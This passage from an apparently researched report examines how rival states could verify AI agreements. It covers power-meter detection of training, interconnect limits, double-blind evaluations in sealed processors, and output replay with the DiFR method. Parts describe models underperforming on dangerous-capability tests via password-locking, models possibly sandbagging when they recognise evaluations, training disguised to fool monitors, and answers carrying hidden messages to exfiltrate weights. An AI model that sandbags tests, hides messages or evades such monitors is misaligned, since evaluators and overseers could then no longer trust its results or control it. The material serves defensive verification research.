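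The verifier could look for such faults by running some training itself and checking whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the honest mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, but not the corrupted threshold, which still let the monitor catch over 99%. The verifier therefore has to supervise the reference recordings, which must span several days because a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Baker and colleagues would record the reference on the verifier's own chips. This would prevent tampering, but it requires the patterns to carry over from one chip to another.

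An alarm from this type of monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a coil on every chip would be expensive, and the verifier would have to protect each one from tampering. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead look for the once-a-second rhythm with a single meter on the building's power supply. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested, so they use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a weak signal as its frequency changes. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

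In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only one was very effective. The strongest version of that disguise hid training in 73% of windows, but combining the windows over a day still caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest. In a small-scale test, a model trained under this disguise needed 93% more compute to perform as well as one trained without it.

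| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings, once a second | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught in the hardest round |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% under the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Coil, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | All flagged | All 188 episodes caught |
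| Kimpson and colleagues | Building meter, two readings a second | Simulation | At least 96% of windows | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |

Kimpson's results look best, but none of the disguises in that study adapted to the detector. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate the building because companies keep measurements from real ones private. Their method covers only training in which the chips work in step, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm. Some data centres install batteries to protect the grid, and these could smooth the rhythm away, in which case the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

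The verifier must also make sure that no power bypasses its meters to reach undeclared chips on the same site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) suggests comparing what a site draws from the grid with what its declared equipment uses. Parshall tested this kind of comparison on recordings from the Caltech campus. Switching on 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, would have stood out at five to seven times the background noise. However, that part of the campus draws about one megawatt, and a large data centre draws a hundred times as much.

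### Why the amount of work is harder to measure

A power meter is much less useful for finding out how many operations a chip has performed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates the largest amount of hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out. That amount is limited by two things, the spare energy and the spare time:

hidden work ≤ the smaller of (spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation) and (spare time × speed of hidden work)

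The spare energy exists because operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, one operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers' values. The verifier has to accept a reading at the top of that range, since honest work might have used that much. If the declared work used less, the difference could have powered hidden work at as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

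In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. In the remaining 58% of the time, the chip could run hidden work on 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, so the hidden work could reach 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. There would be enough spare energy for all of this work, so the meter could not rule any of it out. This is a theoretical maximum, but in an experiment the same team hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

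The limit becomes tighter as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of this table adds to the ones above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, measured by running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI work in the tests | 0.071 |
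| The chip was never cold during the measurement | 0.059 |

Lowering the limit from 1.16 to 0.34 also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. Even a limit of 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden computation in a large cluster. If that figure carried over from one A100 to 100,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, a state could hide a training run of 10^26 operations in about 200 days.

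Recognising the kind of work is easier than measuring the amount, because it depends on timing. A state can easily change the energy used per operation, but it can't easily remove the rhythm of training without slowing the run or making the model learn less from each token. Power sensors therefore suit a ban on all training better than a cap on its size. If a site is allowed to do some fine-tuning, the sensors will detect it, but the verifier still has to work out how large the run is.

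A state could also keep a promise to run only inference on its declared chips and still use them to support training elsewhere. The chips could run finished models to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Power sensors cannot detect this, so the verifier would also need to know where the outputs go.

### Limiting the links between chips

States could rely less on sensors if they made large training runs physically impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a model serving users mostly receives and produces text. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed pods of chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A more flexible version would set an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total capacity of their links.

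The cap on link speed would have to be very low. MIRI's draft treaty would let small unregistered clusters have links of up to 25 gigabits a second, and Parshall finds that this limit would do little to hinder training spread over many sites. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post that compares ways to do so, estimates that states could securely limit links to 100 kilobits a second with a year of preparation. A terabyte of weights would take about five minutes to cross a 25-gigabit link and about two and a half years to cross a 100-kilobit link. The slower link could still carry roughly 3,000 tokens of text a second.

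MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. It also says Amodo has built a prototype limiter for a server tray, a module that holds a few chips. This kind of limiter needs only information about the traffic, such as its volume, whereas a network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic itself.

The limits would interfere with legitimate inference on models too large for one pod. Each pod could still train on its own. Eight H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^24 operations at 40% of their rated speed, but they could fine-tune an existing model much sooner.

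### Wiping the memory

A training run has to keep the weights it has learned so far, so regular memory wipes would interrupt it. To wipe a machine's memory, the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill it and then checks that the machine has stored them all. Random numbers can't be compressed, so the machine has to overwrite whatever was there. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, on Amodo's blog, estimates that this would take about 43 minutes for a tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips, not counting disks and other permanent storage. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the machine's time. Inspectors would also have to prevent the state from saving the weights elsewhere and reloading them after the wipe.

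*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says memory wipes may be impractical because they would have to erase more than 99.99% of a server rack's memory, some of which is controlled by firmware that outsiders can't inspect. Even 0.01% of a terabyte is 100 megabytes, enough to store a small set of changes to a model. The post is more optimistic about having machines prove how much of their memory or computing power is already in use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats memory checks as an optional addition to network taps.

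### Switching chips off

The surest way to stop a chip from training is to cut its power. Inspectors could disconnect the racks, seal them and return to count the chips. Between visits, a simple power meter would show whether anyone had reconnected the racks. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured idle A100s at 63–96 watts, and a busy one draws about 370. Disconnection is easier to check than a promise to leave chips idle, because a disconnected chip draws nothing, while an idle one can start work within seconds.

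A large shutdown would also be visible from outside, because the data centre would draw less power from the grid and its cooling towers would stop. The verifier would learn nothing about the state's models. But the owner would lose all use of the chips, including for inference, so states might accept a shutdown only for a short pause or for part of their stock. A state that left the agreement could break the seals and quickly restart the chips.

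### What the sensors could reveal

Attackers can use similar sensors to steal secrets. Researchers have worked out a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a graphics chip. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also recovered weights. The team held a probe over a small Nvidia chip, sampled its electromagnetic emissions 20 billion times a second, and extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image-processing network. The largest Llama 3.1 model has more than a billion times as many weights. The team also detected leakage from a graphics card running a language model from one metre away, through glass.

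Users' text may also be at risk, at least in mixture-of-experts models. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages using only a record of which experts, or parts of the model, had handled each token. They worked from the expert selections directly, not from a sensor recording, but they name side channels as one way an attacker might obtain those selections. Adding noise made the text harder to recover but did not fully protect it.

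Sampling less often would probably remove most of this risk while keeping the check effective. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, their classifier did almost as well. The probe used to recover weights in *Kraken* sampled about 500,000 times faster. A building meter that takes two readings a second reveals even less, because each reading combines the work of thousands of chips on many tokens. However, none of these detection studies tested whether weights or text could be extracted from its recordings, and the evidence for the building meter comes only from simulations.

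The type of sensor matters as well as its speed. The antenna in *Kraken* took only four million readings a second, fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's coil, but it was tuned to the frequency of the chip's clock. A cautious host would allow only current sensors and require a physical filter that blocks fast signals, because a verifier could later raise a limit set in software.

Even slow readings show when a data centre is busy, which could reveal a surge in military or commercial activity. A sealed device could analyse the readings on site and release only alarms. Kimpson's method would reveal more, because the state has to declare every type of work its chips do and let the verifier watch while it records each one.

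## Could states share safety test results that a rival would believe?

Power meters and chip registries can show what a state's computers are doing, but only testing a finished model can show whether it is dangerous. Two rivals could agree to test every new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to share the results with each other.

A developer that tests its own models can influence the scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading AI company tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and published the top scorer. It also cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models, which can happen by accident. Both problems make a model look better than it is. A state bound by a safety agreement would instead want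 a low score for dangerous abilities, which is easier to fake because any model can give wrong answers, while only a capable one can reliably answer hard questions.

### Methods, results or access

Rivals could at least exchange testing methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network that completed its first joint guidance on testing in July 2026. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Singapore, but not China.

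Rivals have shared safety methods before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this example and compare four areas of AI safety work. They think rivals could most easily cooperate on verification research and written protocols, because neither needs to reveal much that the other side doesn't know. Shared infrastructure is harder because the computers could be used for other purposes. Model testing is also harder, because a good test includes techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own.

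Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals begin with less sensitive tests, such as checking whether a model produces false or biased content. These would give the two sides practice, but an agreement about weapons would still require testing models for weapons-related capabilities.

Exchanging results goes further, but Scher and Thiergart think self-reported scores give very little confidence on their own. The rival can't tell whether the developer tested the model it later released, or whether the questions were hard enough. It may not even know what the test was. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in September that the American government's framework for deciding which frontier models companies may release was still largely secret. A Chinese official who heard that a model had passed would not know what the tests were.

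The rival would learn most if it, or someone it trusted, ran the test. Allies already do this, as when the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access. Usually the tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the same weakness in many proposals for secure testing, which protect the model's owner but let it see the whole test. Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores also require the prover to see the questions.

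### Who could examine both sides' secrets?

If an American institute tested a Chinese model, the test questions would stay with the Americans, but China would have to trust the institute with the model. A neutral state or international body might be easier to accept. Baker and colleagues expect states to be more willing to trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a new body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a template for inspection agreements. A quicker compromise, which Baker and colleagues mention, is a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries.

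A neutral body would also need good test questions, but the states that know most about biological and nuclear weapons would hesitate to share that knowledge with an international staff. A body that held both the questions and the models would be an attractive target for spies.

The rivals could instead build a trusted cluster, where neither side has to hand its secrets to a person. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it knows the prover hasn't tampered with the test. The prover controls the room, limits what data can leave, blocks radio signals, watches the operators and searches them on the way out. The verifier could not take the computers home afterwards, because their memory might still hold the weights.

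Someone or something has to conduct the test inside the cluster. The simplest choice is a fixed program that runs through prepared questions and reports a score, but it can't follow up a suspicious answer. Human testers can, but they will remember what they saw, so Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteers. An AI tester could also follow up, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "evaluations bot" that the two states would build together, but each state would have to check that the other had not planted a hidden instruction in it.

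### How inspectors can check a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear arms control has already produced equipment that lets inspectors check a secret object without revealing it to them. An inspector could measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a real warhead, but a full measurement would reveal details of the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier.

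The detector sends its readings to a computer inside a shielded box. The computer checks agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium, and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees. The three parties ended their joint work without putting the system into use.

Both sides have to trust the box. The inspector worries that a hidden switch could turn the light green for a fake, and the host worries that a hidden memory chip could store the readings. To address both worries, they can build several identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle, while the host keeps the one that measured the warhead.

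In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare an item under inspection with a reference warhead without using a computer. The inspector might choose the reference warhead at random from a deployed missile. A source fires neutrons through each object into detectors containing a gel that forms a visible bubble when a neutron hits it.

Suppose the real design lets 300 counts through to one detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The host secretly loads each detector in advance with the counts it needs to reach that total, which is 700 for this one. If the item is genuine, every detector ends up at about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 500 counts through to the same detector would bring it to about 1,200.

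The host could try to load the detectors so that a fake would pass. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets that should be identical, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other item. A set loaded to suit the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead and giving a wrong reading. Five rounds would catch the host 97% of the time. Glaser and other researchers demonstrated the comparison in 2016 with metal test objects instead of warheads.

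A trusted cluster works much like an information barrier, and random selection could help both sides check its equipment. But the warhead methods only need to confirm that an object has certain physical properties or matches another object. A hash can already show whether two AI models match. Finding out what a model can do is harder, because no fixed physical property corresponds to giving dangerous help with biological weapons.

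An AI tester has to hide the test questions from the host, while a warhead inspector has no secrets to protect from the warhead's owner. A leak during AI testing would also harm the host more, because stolen weights are ready to use, while a stolen warhead design still has to be built.

### A test inside a sealed processor

Instead of building a new facility, rivals could run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed part of a processor described earlier. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to show an American institute that its new model gives little help with biological weapons. The test might go like this:

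1. The two sides agree on the software. Each may hide parts of its own code, provided that a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
2. One side starts the machine, and both sides use hardware attestation to check that it is running the agreed software.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights. The institute sends in its encrypted questions and a program to mark the answers.
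4. Once both sides have approved the computation, the machine puts the questions to the model.
5. The machine releases the score, with a signed statement that ties it to a hash of the model and a hash of the test.
6. The machine shuts down and destroys the key to its encrypted memory.

Trask and colleagues describe most of this procedure, and the signed statement in step 5 comes from *Attestable Audits* (2025). The hash of the weights serves as the model's fingerprint. When the developer later deploys a model, TEEs on its servers can hash the weights, and the institute can check that the two fingerprints match. *Attestable Audits* also describes attaching a signed statement to each reply, linking it to the model, the prompt and the test result.

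That scheme can run the test only on smaller or compressed models. A developer with a larger model would have a TEE compress it and sign a statement that the compressed copy came from the full model. The institute would then have to accept the copy's score as a fair guide to the full model, which might be better at dangerous tasks.

### What the pilots achieved

Organisations have tried this kind of test at least three times:

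| Trial | Model | Questions | Did both sides have real secrets to protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the British institute, 2024 | GPT-2, an old public model | Five rows of a public biology dataset | No |
| Google DeepMind and AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused questions from the AILuminate safety test | Yes |
| Google DeepMind and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private questions about harmful content in Singapore | Yes |

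*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that in the 2024 trial, the test took under two hours to run and either side could refuse any computation. The protection was incomplete because Anthropic could read the code that put the questions to the model, and the evaluators could see the model's architecture.

The 2026 trials protected information that its owners wanted to keep secret. AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes outside testing of AI, used questions that no model had ever processed, about subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenMined, which wrote the software that coordinated the trials, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies, and that neither tester could see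 the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, suggest that governments could use the method for highly sensitive tests.

Rivals would need much stronger guarantees than these partners did. Google made the model, ran the cloud computers and provided the service that signed and checked the evidence that the processor was sealed. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't work together against the user, but a government might be able to order them to.

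Some of Google's software also stayed hidden, because rewriting it with only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted that the checking program in step 1 could not cover that code. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check that it matched its published source, because rebuilding it requires private signing keys.

Trask and colleagues published no scores and described no attempt to break the protection. They used a single H100, but the largest models need many chips working together. The main burden was legal agreements and code review rather than computing time, and that work would probably take much longer between hostile governments than between partners.

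### How much a low score proves

Scher and Thiergart say a credible test must examine the right model, protect both sides' secrets, and measure what it is meant to measure. They regard the first two requirements as narrow engineering problems and the third as a long-term scientific one, so even a secure test of the right model can give the wrong answer.

One reason is weak elicitation, where the tester fails to bring out the model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that adding a phrase of this kind raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. A tester who didn't know the trick would have badly underestimated the model. Newer models reason this way without prompting, but after a test, users may still find better tools or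 instructions than the tester had.

A developer could also train a model to hide an ability. Petrie and colleagues argue that secret questions make this harder, because a developer that hasn't seen the questions can't train the model to fail them. But the developer could still train the model to do badly on the whole subject. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. A state could release such a model with a low score and give the password to its own laboratories.

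A tester who can retrain the model has a better chance of finding hidden abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* that training on a few good examples was often enough to recover abilities that models had been trained to hide unless given a password. Rivals could allow retraining inside a trusted cluster and then destroy the retrained copy. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out a sufficiently advanced model's full ability.

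Some models may deliberately underperform if they can recognise a test, even without instruction from the developer. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. More capable models will probably do better.

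A sealed test may be especially easy to recognise, because the developer's software can often detect that it is running in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The rule about approved functions stops hidden code from sending the test questions out, but the code could still make the model behave more cautiously during the test. The two sides could reduce this risk by requiring the same software in the test and in ordinary use. They could also mix the test questions with real users' requests, although the facility would then have to protect the users' data as well.

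States would also have to agree whether to test safeguards or abilities. The questions in the 2026 trials were designed to elicit harmful content, so a model could do well by refusing to answer. A good result is useful evidence about a model that the public can reach only through a guarded service, but much weaker evidence about what the developer, or a thief who had removed the safeguards, could do with the same weights. To measure ability, the tester needs a version that doesn't refuse.

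Even an honestly run test has some random error, which a developer could exploit by repeating the test. Suppose a model passes if it answers no more than 20% of 200 dangerous questions correctly, and its true rate is 25%. It would pass by luck about 6% of the time. If the developer could run the test 27 times with new questions each time, the model's chance of passing at least once would be about 80%. An agreement would therefore have to require a record of every attempt, including the failures.

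A passing score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. The fingerprints would then no longer match, but the verifier would not learn how much the model had changed. Repeating the whole test after every small correction would be slow. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of changes, which could show that a new version differs only slightly from the tested one, but nobody has yet made such records secure enough. A small change can also have a large effect if it removes the safeguards.

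The fingerprint also doesn't detect changes outside the weights. A developer could connect the model to a laboratory robot or let it reason for longer, and the hash would stay the same. If the model is publicly available, the rival could repeat some of the test through the public service and compare the results. The developer would see those questions, so the rival would have to use ones it didn't need to keep secret.

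Shared tests can confirm that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can confirm that it is safe. If a model correctly answers secret questions about weapons, the state can't easily deny that the model has that ability.

### What the tests would give away

A detailed test on biological weapons shows what its writers know and which steps they consider difficult. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer trying to build a dangerous ability can use a good test of it as a target.

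If the questions stay hidden from the developer, however, the tester could slip in some that are unrelated to safety. For example, it might ask about a secret aircraft to find out whether the developer had trained the model on military documents. To guard against this, the tester could use a hash commitment to fix its questions in advance, and a neutral expert would open a random sample after the test. If 5% of the questions were unrelated to safety, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time.

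Scores reveal a state's strengths. If a model does very well on a test of breaking into networks, the rival learns roughly how good the other side's cyber tools may be. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals less, though the rival still learns from a "fail" that the state has a dangerous model. Neither kind of result can expose much of the model's weights. A score on 200 questions has 201 possible values, so it contains less than eight bits of information, while the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up trillions of bits. Baker and colleagues also propose that the software let the tester's program run the model without reading individual weights.

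The model's full answers are more valuable than its scores because a rival can train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said even the smallest of the three campaigns involved over 150,000 exchanges.

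A test of 10,000 questions would produce less than a tenth of a percent of that total, too little to copy a model's general abilities. It might still help a rival improve at one narrow skill, especially if the answers included the model's reasoning. In the AVERI trial, the institute's own staff read and judged the answers. Rivals would more likely want a program to mark the answers inside the sealed machine, so that only the score came out. The tester would then have to trust the program's marking, and could not read a strange answer to find out whether the model had failed to understand the question or had avoided it on purpose.

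## Could states verify limits on which models are deployed?

Testing a model protects people only if the state then uses the model that passed. Rivals might agree to serve only models that have passed agreed tests, not to publish the weights of models above a set level of danger, not to use certain models in their own research, or to block certain uses. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives sample rules that the United States and China might adopt. The rules would require approval even for models used only by a developer's own staff, and would ban uses such as covert influence campaigns, fraud and help with weapons of mass destruction.

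### What a rival can see from outside

Publishing weights is the easiest of these acts to detect, because a rival can download the files and test the model on its own computers with secret questions. But nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so the verifier discovers the violation too late to undo it. A state could also post the weights anonymously and blame a thief. If it had already handed over hashes of its models, a match would prove where the files came from, but changing a single weight would prevent a match. The two sides would then have to compare the weights themselves in a trusted cluster. A private transfer to an ally would leave no public trace.

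A public service reveals less, because a rival with an account sees only the answers. For open-weight models, the answers can be enough to check which model is running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when some companies served the open model Kimi K2, its use of software tools was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. Cankaya points out in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that this kind of check works only if the customer can run the model for comparison. A state could also recognise its rival's accounts and give them the approved model while serving everyone else a different one.

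| Restriction | Visible from outside | What the verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish no weights above a danger line | Any public release | Proof of who released them |
| Serve only approved models | The public service's answers | Proof of which model wrote them |
| Keep certain models out of internal research | Almost nothing | A record of the developer's own use |
| Block certain uses | Whether the public service refuses test requests | A check on what real users ask for, including the state itself |

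### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A model is little use unless its answers reach someone. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, which would let a verifier check where the answers came from:

1. Inspectors confirm that all traffic in and out passes through the device. It sits where the data centre removes the internet's encryption, so it handles readable text.
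2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet where the state could hide a message, such as port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
3. It hashes the contents in batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The state stores the contents, with a list of the requests and answers in each batch.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random.
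5. The state loads the matching requests and the declared model into the trusted cluster, which runs the model again, rebuilds the batch and hashes it.
6. If the new hash matches the original, the cluster checks whether the model is on the approved list. Only the agreed result leaves.

For example, suppose the device hashes 150 packets at a time and each packet carries one token. The data centre sends an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the state has to supply both requests to reproduce that hash.

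The device has to fingerprint requests as well as answers. Otherwise a state could have a forbidden model write an answer, paste it into a prompt and tell the approved model to repeat it. Replaying that prompt would reproduce the answer, but the request fingerprints would show that the prompt never entered the building.

Storing the contents is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes a year, assuming it wraps every token in its own message. Hard drives for this would have cost about €22.5 million in early 2026, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The verifier needs to replay very little of this data. As in the earlier sampling example, 3,200 random checks would probably expose even small-scale misreporting.

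### How each side watches the other's equipment

The verifier's hashing processor handles readable traffic, so the state will worry that the processor might send some of it to the verifier. The state's own equipment carries the outgoing hashes, so the verifier will worry that the equipment might alter them. Cankaya and colleagues address both worries with the passive optical splitters described earlier, which have no processor to hack. One-way optical parts stop the listener from sending anything back.

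A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the state a copy of everything the hashing processor sends. The state hashes its own records and checks that the results match and that the processor sends nothing else. The processor might still leak information by sending some hashes slightly early or late, so the state's equipment puts them back on a regular schedule. Another splitter after that equipment lets the verifier check that it hasn't changed the hashes.

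The device also needs random numbers to overwrite the packets, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each side's equipment therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can control the result.

So neither side has to trust the other's processors. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to the replay, where each side supplies its own computers and they compare results before releasing anything.

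Nobody has yet built the complete device, but its main parts exist. The German stock exchange, for instance, uses similar network taps to time-stamp trades. The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables. A state might send signals out by radio, through the power lines or as changes in heat, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring to detect these. The device also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so a state might be able to smuggle in a forbidden model disguised as users' files.

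### Why a replay gives a different answer

Models usually choose each token partly at random. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so the verifier can repeat the choices if the state records the seed. The answers may still differ because of the rounding problem mentioned earlier.

Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a chip keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that gave one large model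 the same request 1,000 times, with no random choices, and got 80 different answers.

Requiring an exact match would therefore fail many honest states, but a loose test would make cheating easier. The DiFR method measures whether rounding could explain each difference. The verifier feeds the request and the state's answer through the model and calculates which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the same seed and the preceding text. This way, an early difference doesn't spoil the comparison at later positions. It is also faster than generating the answer again, because the chip can process all the positions at once.

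More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. When a token doesn't match, the verifier compares the scores it calculated for its own top choice and for the state's token. Rounding could easily have changed the choice if the scores were 8.31 and 8.30, but not if they were 8.3 and 5.1. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compressing only the model's working memory was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Such changes are hard to detect because a slightly altered model often produces the same token as the original more than 95% of the time, so a completely different model should be easier to spot. However, the tests did not include a model lightly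 retrained to remove its safeguards, which might answer most ordinary requests in almost the same way as the original.

The method was weaker on the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model when honest runs came from different types of chip. Averaging the gaps then did not reliably detect the smallest changes, though other ways of combining them worked better. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Because the verifier needs the model's weights, rivals could use DiFR on secret models only inside a trusted cluster.

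A variant that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations needs only about two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. But it can't show that the approved model wrote the text. A state could have a forbidden model write an answer, run the finished text through the approved model and submit the record of that calculation. Rivals would also need the seed-based check, and would have to fix the seeds before the model wrote its answers.

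### Messages hidden in the answers

Any tolerance for rounding also lets a server hide messages in its choice between plausible words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies a thief who has taken over a company's server and sends out the weights this way. A state under a treaty could use the same method to get the results of forbidden work past the network tap.

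For the 30-billion-parameter model, the detector cut the information a thief could hide in the answers to less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise carry. If a company sent out one terabyte of answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The result assumes that the thief has no other way to get the model out, cannot tamper with the logs and cannot predict which answers the company will check.

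A large data centre sends out far more text. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same leak rate to 200,000 chips running at full capacity and calculate a leak of about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. At that rate, the hidden channel could carry over two million tokens a second from a forbidden model, which is less than 1% of the data centre's output but far more than a research team could read.

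Checking many answers together makes a small leak easier to detect. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), honest replays differed on 0.4–1.75% of tokens. The paper's method adds up suspicious differences across answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm at about 1%. It worked less well on the two mixture-of-experts models, where honest differences were more common. It was also poor at detecting slow leaks by an attacker who knew the seed, as a state running its own servers would.

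Making the replay exact would be a better solution. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. When the tests used the same weights, type of chip, software and number of simultaneous requests, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results. The exceptions came from software, used for some compressed models, that adds the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish. A state would have to avoid such software and record the settings it uses, which would barely slow its models.

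Exact replay might not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 typical requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take at least 30 server processors. A verifier could supply these processors itself and would not have to trust Nvidia. So far the program imitates only Nvidia chips and does not cover mixtures of experts, the design of most frontier models.

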